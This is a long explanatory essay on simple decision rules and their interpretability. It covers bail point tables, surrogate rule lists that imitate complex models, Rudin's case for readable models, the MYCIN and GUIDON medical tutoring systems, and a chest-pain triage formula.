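Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, call their method "select-regress-and-round". The analyst first selects a few features, starting with the most useful one and adding whichever improves the predictions most, up to a chosen limit. The next step is to fit a logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum the Dutch police used in CAS, to those features alone. Finally, the analyst rescales the weights so that the largest becomes a chosen whole number *M*, and rounds the rest:

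points for a feature = round(*M* × its weight ÷ the largest weight)

Suppose the regression gives two features weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and *M* is 3. The first gets 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 3 points. The second gets 3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which rounds to 1. The first feature now counts three times as much as the second, instead of about 2.7 times. This small distortion lets people add up the score in their heads.

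Jung and colleagues had 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office, covering 2010 to 2015, with 64 facts about each. Judges there could legally consider only the risk of a missed court date. They released 69% of defendants on recognizance, and 15% of those missed a date. For this problem the researchers skipped the selection step, because age and earlier missed court dates were already known to be strong predictors. They set *M* to 10 and got this table:

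| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone who scores below 10.5. A 28-year-old who has missed one court date scores 10 and is released, while a 24-year-old with the same record scores 12 and has to post bail. The whole table fits in one sentence: release everyone who has never missed a date, anyone over 25 who has missed one, anyone over 30 who has missed two, and everyone over 50. The last part looks odd, since a 51-year-old could miss ten court dates and still be released, but a judge can notice this in a minute and object to it.

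The researchers estimate that judges who followed this rule would release 84% of defendants. Half as many people would face bail, and the share of all defendants who miss a court date would rise from 13.3% to 13.6%. The researchers also built a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Theirs had 1,000 trees and used all the available facts except race, and it did almost exactly as well as the two-fact table. Nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases could have released more people, and had fewer of them miss court, by following some threshold.

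The judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half, although they saw a similar mix of people. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older ones who had missed one.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found something similar in Harris County, Texas. They fitted small decision trees to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates, to describe the magistrates rather than the defendants. On similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For 17 of the 21, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had first removed the 18% of cases that no good tree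 could get right. Counting those cases as failures lowers 85% to roughly 70% for a typical magistrate.

The researchers read the files of 100 of the cases they had removed, and every one involved an error in the records or a fact missing from the data. One magistrate had released a man charged with assaulting a family member and refused to release another man on the same charge, because the second assault was much more violent. A table with two inputs also leaves out how violent the assault was, so a judge sometimes has a good reason to depart from it.

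### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

Comparing judges with a rule is difficult because of a problem researchers call selective labels. If a judge sets bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come to court if released without it. The two-fact rule would release many of these defendants without bail, and its success depends on how they would have behaved.

Jung and colleagues split their cases into thirds. They used the first third to build the rules. On the second they trained a separate model to estimate each defendant's chance of missing court, once under release and once under bail. On the last third they scored the rule by averaging one number per defendant:

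- the real outcome (1 for a missed date, 0 otherwise), if the judge had done what the rule recommends;
- the estimated chance of a missed date under the rule's recommendation, if the judge had done the opposite.

Suppose the rule would release two defendants. The judge released the first, and he came to court, so he counts as 0. The judge set bail for the second, and the model estimates a 30% chance that she would miss court if released, so she counts as 0.3. The average for the two is 0.15.

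This works only if the records contain everything relevant that the judge knew. If judges set bail for people who seemed unreliable in the courtroom, the estimates for those people will be too optimistic. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation separately for each judge. Some judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so their estimates used mostly real outcomes, and the estimated share of missed court dates was still 12% to 14%. The researchers also assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimate by half a percentage point, or by about one point when the trait tripled the odds.

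Both shifts are larger than the 0.3-point rise in missed dates, so that figure is less exact than it looks. But releases rise by 15 points, and a hidden trait would need a very strong effect to outweigh that gain. The case for the rule is weaker on practical use, because no court tried it. Judges who had the table might overrule it in the wrong cases. Nor did anyone test whether judges who had studied the table would decide better without it in front of them. The builders of the medical program MYCIN found that rules that predict well can work poorly for teaching, and some researchers now choose tips for their expected effect on people's decisions.

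### Point scores that courts already use

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive a short score, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce whole-number scores for the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that the rules its algorithm extracts from complex models, when set out as a scorecard, look much like the Public Safety Assessment and APACHE II, which hospitals use to grade how ill a patient is. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that write short medical checklists, and a survey of clinicians on which of two scoring systems would be easier to apply at the bedside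 under time pressure.

The Public Safety Assessment was tested more rigorously than the two-fact table. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge would see it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the first randomised field trial of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from the trial. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were no more accurate. The recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

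This seems to contradict Jung and colleagues, whose rule did better than nearly every judge. The threshold may explain part of the difference. Jung and colleagues could pick a lenient one, while in Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. In Utah the recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial in which judges who had not seen the assessment demanded cash bail against its advice in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who had seen it. The points are the same everywhere, but a judge also needs to know where her county set the threshold, and why.

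Imai and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not whether bail would change that outcome. Bail makes no difference to people who would stay out of trouble either way or be arrested again either way. It stops others from committing a crime, and may lead a few to commit one. Two defendants with the same high score can belong to different groups, so a judge who reads a high score as an instruction to set bail has misunderstood it, even if she has memorized the points.

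### Rules that only imitate a model

Jung and colleagues fitted their rule to what defendants did, so a court could use it in place of the random forest. A surrogate, or rule-based summary of a model, may look identical, but the analyst fits it to the model's predictions, and the model stays in use. If the model is wrong about young defendants, a surrogate that matches it closely will be wrong about them too.

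Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, built a tool that extracts such a summary from any classifier and displays it to experts who know little about machine learning. The extraction has four steps:

1. Estimate how the features are distributed in the training data, including which values tend to occur together.
2. Draw a large sample of made-up but realistic cases from that distribution.
3. Run the model on every made-up case and record its answer.
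4. Fit a rule list to those answers. A rule list is a series of if-then rules read from the top, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer.

Made-up cases are useful because the model can label as many as the analyst likes, and because they show how it behaves on people unlike those in the records. She then uses real cases that she set aside to measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the rule list and the model agree.

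Ming and colleagues tried this on seven public data sets with neural networks and another type of complex model. Average fidelity ranged from 87% to 98%, and was about 90% for neural networks that predicted diabetes. Generating more made-up cases raised fidelity but also made the lists much longer. The researchers suggest adding cases until fidelity is good or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules. People may be able to manage a list that long on a screen with filters, but no judge will remember 60 rules.

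Suppose a court runs a complex model on 1,000 defendants and gives its judges a rule list with 90% fidelity, meaning that the list and the model disagree on 100 of them. A judge who sees both answers will notice that she has no explanation for those cases, but a judge who has memorised the list and believes she knows how the model works will be wrong about the model's answer in all 100 without noticing. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If the 100 are all the defendants under 21, the list matches the model for every older defendant but for none of the younger ones. RuleMatrix guards against this by displaying a separate fidelity figure for each rule.

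*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates with perfect fidelity, which must give the same answer as the model for every case in the domain of interest. Even then, the reasons for the answers can differ, as in the invented hospital, where the model used kidney function and the rule used age.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of simplifying a random forest on 67 data sets and 11 simulated problems, and none was best at everything. One method picks out the single most typical tree in the forest. In two of the simulations, this tree matched the forest best in the variables it used but worst in its predictions. When the true effects were simple, a plain weighted sum reproduced the predictions well but used a rather different set of variables. An analyst therefore has to decide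 whether practitioners need to anticipate the model's predictions or to know which variables it relies on. Three of the 12 methods would also be harder to adopt, because they depended on software that the main public archive for the programming language R had withdrawn after its faults went unfixed.

### A summary that hid what mattered

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how a summary that gives the wrong reasons for a model's decisions affects trust among people who know the law. They asked law students familiar with bail decisions which facts a model should never use, and the students most often named race and gender. They then built a bail model that used both. Almost none of the students who saw the model's actual rules would have deployed it. Other students saw a rule summary that agreed with the model in nearly every case but mentioned earlier jail terms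 and missed court dates instead of race and gender. Most of them said they would trust the model.

The groups had only about ten students each, but the gap between them was very wide. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Like the bar exam display that made a discriminatory model look good, the summary contained no false figures. It could leave out race because other facts about a defendant carried much the same information. An analyst could accidentally produce a similar summary just by dropping features that the audience finds distasteful. Six other students could ask for separate summaries of how the model treated different groups of defendants, and only one of them trusted the model. Printing a list of all the model's features beside the summary would be simpler still.

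The opposite mistake is possible too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict new arrests, of racial bias, partly on the strength of a simple model that imitated it using race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the answers of a model that never looks at it. (COMPAS could still treat groups unequally through those other facts.)

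### Rudin's argument for using the simple model itself

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke who also worked on the Harris County study, thinks courts and hospitals should stop using surrogates to justify models that nobody can read, and should build models simple enough to read instead. She argues that if a surrogate matched the model completely, the model would be unnecessary. If it doesn't match completely, people can't know when to believe the surrogate, and so they can't know when to believe the model either.

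Rudin's main example is a model with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see at once that the three rules leave out how serious the present crime is, and can allow for it. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. Lakkaraju and Bastani's students could have seen that the first rule depends on sex, and would presumably have objected to it.

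The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and both Ming and colleagues and Lakkaraju and Bastani more or less assume this. Rudin calls it a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as ages and past offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

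Jung and colleagues' results put a rough price on simplicity. They applied select-regress-and-round to 22 public data sets, allowing at most five features and between −3 and 3 points for each. The average area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis models, was 87%, about the same as for ordinary regressions that used every feature, but random forests reached 92%. The researchers explain why the loss is not greater by treating simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores:

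AUC of the rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) ÷ √(1 + γ))

AUC is the area under the curve, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores among people with the same outcome. When γ is 0.5, an AUC of 92% falls to 87%. Fairly crude points can therefore still sort most people correctly, because a small error in the score changes the classification only of people near the threshold.

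Rudin also says that rounding tends to produce inaccurate scores, and she prefers algorithms that search directly for the best whole-number points. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with one of these algorithms, SLIM, which they allowed to run for up to six hours per model. Both were right in 86% of cases on average. Rounding seems good enough for most analysts, and it takes no special software.

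Depending on the task, a gap of five points may be acceptable in exchange for a rule that a nurse can apply without a computer, or it may lead to deaths. Jung and colleagues chose tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the given facts. They left out image recognition, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark" means nothing to anyone. Rudin accepts that some important decision might need a model nobody can read, but writes that she has never come across one.

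Essay grading may have no short, faithful summary. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried to reproduce a language model's marks from measurable features of the writing. Summaries organised around readable concepts matched the marks only moderately. The best surrogate left 5% to 19% of the variation in marks unexplained, and it was a random forest, which a teacher could not read. The study imitated one model's marks and did not look for a simpler way to grade, so a short rule might still grade essays well.

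For tasks like this, the survey of optimisation methods describes a compromise in which an analyst trains a short rule for the cases it handles well, leaves the rest to a complex model, and reports the share of cases the rule covers. Practitioners would then know which decisions they can check against the rule and which they have to accept based on the complex model's track record.

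## MYCIN and GUIDON: rules that diagnosed well but taught badly

A judge could memorise the two-fact bail table in a few minutes and still not know why it works or when to ignore it. Researchers at Stanford ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to use the rules of a successful program called MYCIN to teach medical students.

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons from knowledge its builders have written down. It advised doctors on which organisms might be causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) reports that the team developed about 450 rules over four years of work with physicians. The rules came from experts, not from patient records, whereas Jung and colleagues used an algorithm to fit the bail table to data.

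The team tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and published the results in 1979. Eight specialists from other institutions rated ten treatment plans for each patient without knowing who had proposed them. One plan was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had received, seven came from Stanford physicians and one came from a medical student. The specialists rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford faculty members among the physicians averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

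MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the test does not show that it was better than a good specialist. The test measured whether experts approved, not whether patients recovered, and the experts often disagreed. Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1979), in *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis*, conclude only that MYCIN was comparable to the Stanford faculty, which seems right.

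Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor had to suspect one of them before using it. It ran on a large research computer that ordinary hospitals did not have. It also had no access to patients' records, so the doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions.

### What the WHY command could explain

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked up all the rules that could help and checked their conditions. If it lacked the information to check a condition, it tried other rules that might supply it, or prompted the doctor for it.

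The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977) that both experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example. MYCIN asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help it determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, because a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN replies that it wants to find out whether Smith has received corticosteroids, because a patient who is not immunosuppressed definitely has not. After a third WHY, it produces Rule 543, which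 has four conditions:

- the infection is meningitis;
- only circumstantial evidence is available;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 to 1. In rules about causes, they combine how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, so 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance.

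The doctor now knows which rule needs the answer, but not why steroid use suggests *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN could not give this reason because it was not in the program. It responded to every WHY by showing the rule that used the doctor's answer and the goal that rule served, so asking again only produced another rule.

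### A tutor that used the same rules

The team had always expected MYCIN to teach. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a history of the project that draws on a report by Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, quotes a 1974 prediction that medical students would make up a large share of MYCIN's regular users. The team later decided that students needed a more active teacher. It believed that MYCIN's rules already contained enough medical knowledge, and that a tutor would need to add only some knowledge of how to teach.

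William Clancey, then a graduate student, built this tutor and called it GUIDON. It was running by early 1979, with about 200 tutoring rules of its own. GUIDON described a patient, and the student asked for more facts and suggested what might be causing the illness. The program compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and tried to infer which rules the student knew.

In one session, the student suggested *Pseudomonas* for a patient with serious burns. MYCIN had several rules that pointed to this organism, including one about burns, one about a low white blood cell count and one about infections caught in hospital. The last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned, so GUIDON inferred that the student had been thinking of the burns. GUIDON's tutoring rules also worked outside medicine. After about an hour of changes, it could teach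 from the rules of a program for structural engineers.

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes an exchange that changed his view of MYCIN's medical rules. A student suspected the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that this age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although one of MYCIN's rules linked ages 15 to 55 with that organism. MYCIN had not yet checked the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON treated the student's reasonable guess as a mistake.

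GUIDON could not accept age as a reason in every rule that mentioned it. Another rule linked alcoholism with a different bacterium in patients over 17. The age condition in that rule only stopped MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. A doctor can tell that age is evidence in one rule and a filter in the other, but both rules had the same form, and MYCIN did not record the difference.

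GUIDON also interpreted everything a student did in terms of MYCIN's rules, so it could not identify a student's own false rules. In August 1978 John Seely Brown, who had built earlier computer tutors, asked the team "What makes a rule click?" and Clancey spent the next few years working on the answer.

### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey concluded that three kinds of knowledge were missing from MYCIN's rules. One was what he calls support, the reason a rule holds. His main example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why he found this rule so hard to understand, although he knew what every word meant.

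Tetracycline binds to a child's growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth, which most people would dislike. The rule includes neither the chemistry nor the dislike. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. If a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, survival matters more than stained teeth, but a doctor who has only memorised the rule might withhold the drug.

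Support for a rule is difficult to collect, because the doctors Clancey questioned often could not justify rules they believed and followed. It also has no natural stopping point, since an explanation of tetracycline soon leads into chemical bonding. He suggests stopping when the explanation reaches something the student already understands. An explanation may not even need to be true to help a student remember a rule. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but low glucose is still a useful sign.

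Clancey doubts that rewriting the rules to follow each step of the disease would work, because doctors usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body and often infer it after making the diagnosis. A student who reasoned through every step would also be slow with ordinary patients. The short rule is better for quick diagnosis, but the causal account is better for learning the rule and handling exceptions, so one set of rules may not be able to do both jobs.

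Structure is the way findings and diseases fall into groups. MYCIN had no record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One of its rules linked a white blood cell count below 2.5 directly to three organisms, and Clancey fills in the missing steps. A low count is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts are prone to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three. The steroid rule rests on the same idea. A student who knows this can work out both rules instead of memorising two seemingly unrelated lists of Latin names.

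Grouping can also simplify a complicated rule. A MYCIN table divided spinal fluid protein levels into five ranges and gave certainty factors for several types of infection in each. An expert told Clancey that he thought of a virus when the level was below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it was above 100. More generally, he took a low level to mean a short illness and a high level to mean a severe or long illness. His version is less precise than the table, but far easier to remember at the bedside.

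The third kind of knowledge is strategy, the plan that determines the order of the questions. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about alcoholism, then a hospital-acquired infection, a throat condition, an ear infection and removal of the spleen. The first and last questions concerned the same organism, but MYCIN asked three that did not in between, because it tried the rules in the order in which the team had entered them. MYCIN did have a sensible higher-level plan, which was to establish first that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial. But this plan existed only in the order of the conditions inside the rules, so GUIDON could not teach it.

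### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, with help from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett often gave students advice that mentioned no particular disease, such as to ask general questions early, or to consider other broad possibilities before going further into infections. NEOMYCIN put this kind of advice in "metarules", which directed the diagnosis without naming diseases, and kept the medical facts separately in a hierarchy of diseases and a network of causes.

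Clancey and Letsinger (1981) show the difference in *NEOMYCIN* by taking apart the alcoholism rule. The order of its conditions became an explicit plan for moving from general to specific diseases, and the age condition became a separate fact about the world. Another condition contained a principle for weighing circumstantial evidence against laboratory results, which MYCIN had repeated in 40 pairs of rules and NEOMYCIN stated separately.

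NEOMYCIN also formed hypotheses early, as doctors do. In a sample case, a four-year-old boy had double vision, and the program immediately considered meningitis. It asked how long the symptoms had lasted, and the answer, 13 days, made it favour a chronic form. Later, to check for leukaemia, it first asked whether his defences against infection were weak for any reason, because a "no" would have ruled out several conditions at once.

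Clancey and Letsinger report that early runs of NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions. They give no figures, and the version in the sample case had only one or two rules for most hypotheses, so the comparison is weak evidence of its accuracy. NEOMYCIN dealt mainly with structure and strategy, and Clancey steered his interviews with physicians away from what he called the "bottomless pit" of support.

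Clancey later recognised that making a strategy explicit can have a drawback. "Ask general questions first" is vague, but a doctor can use it anywhere. Suppose the programmer replaces it with the exact conditions under which it helps, for instance that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program then needs more information and may not apply the advice in other situations where it would help.

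### Rules for which no expert ever had a reason

Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. An analyst who extracts rules from data has no author to ask. In the bail studies, for example, a regression produced the points in the table, so there is no author's reasoning behind them to recover.

Experts can suggest a reason afterwards, but it is a guess that somebody has to test. The Dutch intelligence officers readily found reasons for predictions they could not explain, and a data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study gave a sensible explanation of a scrambled chart. Some extracted rules may have no medical reason behind them. For example, the Epic sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders, which have little to do with how sepsis develops.

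This difference from MYCIN is real but easy to exaggerate, since MYCIN's experts often could not explain their rules either. By 1993 Clancey no longer saw a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct. He recommended recording where an earlier version of the rule had failed and why somebody had changed it. An analyst can do the same for an extracted rule.

Data can also provide some of the support for a rule. If the records are good, an analyst can count how often the rule fails and for which patients, and warn practitioners when to distrust it. But records cannot cover circumstances that have never occurred. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors normally asked whether a patient had been to the valley, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to these patients.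 A doctor who knew why travel mattered could make sense of the cases, while a count of past exceptions would have helped little.

The lesson about structure applies to extracted rules with little change. If an algorithm produces separate rules about steroids, leukaemia and a low white blood cell count, a doctor can group them under weakened immunity even though she didn't help write them. The analyst should then check in the data that the three behave alike. If they don't, the grouping will make the rules easier to remember but less accurate.

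Whether strategy matters depends on the task. A judge usually has the defendant's age and court record on file, so the order she reads them in doesn't affect the score. A doctor has to decide which question to ask or which test to order next, and a table of points doesn't help her with that. The order of the rules can also hide a condition in rule lists like those Ming and colleagues extract. If the first rule puts everyone with heart failure in the high-risk group, a later rule that puts people with diabetes in the low-risk group covers only those without heart failure. A doctor who memorises the later rule on its own will misapply it, much as GUIDON misread the age conditions.

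### No measured evidence that students learned

Clancey's 1979 standard for GUIDON was that a student has learned MYCIN's methods if he or she looks for the relevant facts and draws appropriate conclusions in new and difficult cases. One could test this by giving students such cases with the tutor switched off. But Clancey's accounts of the project from 1979 to 1986 report no such test of GUIDON or NEOMYCIN, and no other measurement of what students learned.

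They contain only a few observations. Clancey and colleagues watched one student run out of ideas and work through a printed list of factors that GUIDON recognised. The list may have helped him finish the case without teaching him what to ask. Clancey also found that Beckett's best student followed the procedure Beckett taught in class. This suggests that a person can learn a general strategy from a good teacher, but the student was a single outstanding one, and he was taught by a person rather than a program.

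The verdict that MYCIN's rules taught badly therefore rests on Clancey's analysis of what GUIDON could not explain, not on students' results. The analysis is convincing about the program's faults, especially in the exchange about *Neisseria*. But it cannot show how much those faults mattered to students, who may have learned a good deal just from working through cases and getting immediate corrections. No one compared students taught from the bare rules with those taught from NEOMYCIN's fuller knowledge. Researchers have since tested whether people learn from rules written by machines.

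In 1993, Clancey wrote that he should have tried something simpler before building GUIDON. He would have given students MYCIN itself, shown them cases it handled well, and challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why. An analyst could set practitioners the same exercise with a rule extracted from data, because practitioners can look for the rule's failures even if nobody knows why it works.

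## Chest pain triage: doctors who learned from a formula they did not use

Clancey's accounts of GUIDON contain no measurement of what students learned. In the late 1980s Lee Green, a doctor at the University of Michigan, found some evidence of learning while testing whether doctors would make better decisions about chest pain if they carried a card of probabilities. The card made no difference, and Green came to think this was because the doctors had already learned which facts mattered.

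### The decision and the formula

Chest pain may mean that the heart muscle is getting too little blood. Doctors call this acute ischemia, and it includes heart attacks. When a hospital admits a patient with chest pain, a doctor chooses between the coronary care unit (CCU), which is an intensive care ward for heart patients, and an ordinary bed, where a monitor can still send the patient's heart rhythm to the nurses.

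A patient with a heart attack may need the coronary care unit (CCU), but *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997) reports that more than half of the people who enter American hospitals with chest pain do not have ischemia. Green and Smith (1988), in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, report that a day in the CCU cost $990 at the rural hospital Green studied, while a day in a monitored ordinary bed cost $597. They add that CCUs are noisy and bad for sleep, and that disoriented patients may be sedated or restrained.

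The Heart Disease Predictive Instrument (HDPI) is a formula that estimates the probability of ischemia from seven findings, which its developers picked from 57 candidates. Four come from the patient:

- pain or pressure in the chest or left arm;
- whether this is the main complaint;
- an earlier heart attack;
- use of nitroglycerin, a drug that relieves heart pain.

The other three come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Two concern the ST segment, the part just after the main spike of each beat. One is whether it is raised or lowered, and the other is whether it is unusually straight. The last is an abnormal T wave, the bump that follows the ST segment.

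The formula is a logistic regression, like the Dutch CAS. Its effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the chance of ischemia divided by the chance of no ischemia. A finding with weight *b* changes them like this:

new odds = old odds × e^*b*

A patient whose main complaint is chest pain, with none of the other findings, has a 19% chance of ischemia, or odds of 0.19 ÷ 0.81 = 0.235. An abnormal T wave has a weight of 1.1278, which multiplies the odds by about 3.1, to roughly 0.73, or a 42% chance. Across all combinations of findings, the probability ranges from 4% to 90%, and a doctor can read it from a printed card, as a judge could with the bail table.

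In 1984 Pozen, D'Agostino and Selker published a trial of the formula at six hospitals. When doctors received the probability, CCU admissions fell by 30% among patients without ischemia, and these patients' share of all CCU admissions fell from 44% to 33%. The researchers reported no increase in missed cases, but an emergency doctor pointed out in a letter, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), that the rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% in the experimental period.

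The formula may have helped by correcting doctors' overestimates of risk. McNutt and Selker asked 86 physicians to judge three cases (*How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?*, 1988). For the least risky patient, the physicians' average estimate of the chance of ischemia was 46%, while the formula gave 19%.

Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, let doctors in the emergency department of a Pittsburgh community hospital decide whether to use the formula. The calculation took a minute at most, but the doctors used it for only two of 71 eligible patients. All six doctors interviewed said that it gave them no new information. Some had also lost confidence in it because a patient with an obvious heart attack could get the same probability as one with a long-standing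 and unrelated ECG abnormality. Corey and Merenstein calculated that even the 30% reduction in the original trial meant a different decision for only one chest pain patient in 16, a benefit rare enough that a doctor could easily fail to notice it.

### The cards in alternate weeks

*What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) describes Green's trial of the formula at a 100-bed hospital in a town of 4,000 people. Residents, doctors still in specialist training, chose each patient's bed with a senior doctor's approval. For a year from July 1988, Green gave the residents plastic cards showing the formula's probabilities one week and took them away the next.

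In weeks with the cards, 17 of 30 patients (57%) went to the CCU, compared with 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. The odds ratio was 1.046, where 1 means no difference, after adjustment for the patient's age, sex and calculated risk, and for the doctor's sex.

But the residents were already sending far fewer patients to the CCU than their predecessors had a few years earlier.

| Period | Patients | Sent to the CCU | Had a heart attack |
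|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988 | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989 (cards in alternate weeks) | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989 | 45 | 64% | 18% |

In November 1987, shortly before the second period, Green gave a talk to the department, presenting his review of the admissions from 1984 and 1985 and describing the formula. The adjusted odds ratio for the second period compared with the first was 0.165.

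An odds ratio of 0.165 means that the odds of admission fell to 16.5% of their old level, but the share of patients admitted fell by less. Suppose a hospital used to send 80% of these patients to the CCU (an invented figure). The odds of admission were 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Multiplying by 0.165 gives new odds of 0.66, which correspond to an admission rate of 0.66 ÷ 1.66, or about 40%, half the old rate.

The residents also seem to have kept the right patients in the CCU. During the trial year, 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks went there at admission, along with fewer than half of the 74 patients without heart attacks. In the first period, at least 73 of the 84 patients without heart attacks had gone to the CCU. Only four patients in the trial year had complications that required the unit. Three were already there, and the fourth had asked not to be resuscitated.

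### What the doctors may have learned

Green and Mehr argue that the talk taught residents which findings to look for. Before the talk, they had probably paid attention to facts that sound relevant but predict little. In interviews after the trial, the residents could not recall the probabilities on the card, but they accurately recalled the findings the probabilities were based on, even several months later.

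Green and Mehr also checked whether someone who knew the findings needed the arithmetic, by applying two crude rules to the patients' records. One rule sent a patient to the CCU if more than two of the seven findings were present. The other sent any patient who had a change in the ST segment, or whose main complaint was chest pain and who had one other finding. Both rules identified patients with heart attacks about as well as the full formula did, and about as well as the residents had after the talk, so a resident could have matched the formula without calculating anything.

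If this is right, the trial could not have detected the benefit. Handing out a tool and then withdrawing it is a good test only if the tool stops helping once it is gone, as a calculator does. In the weeks without the card, residents still had whatever they had learned from it or from the talk, so their decisions improved in both sets of weeks and the difference was close to zero, as it would have been with a useless card. A hospital that tested a sepsis alert by switching it off every other week would have the same problem.

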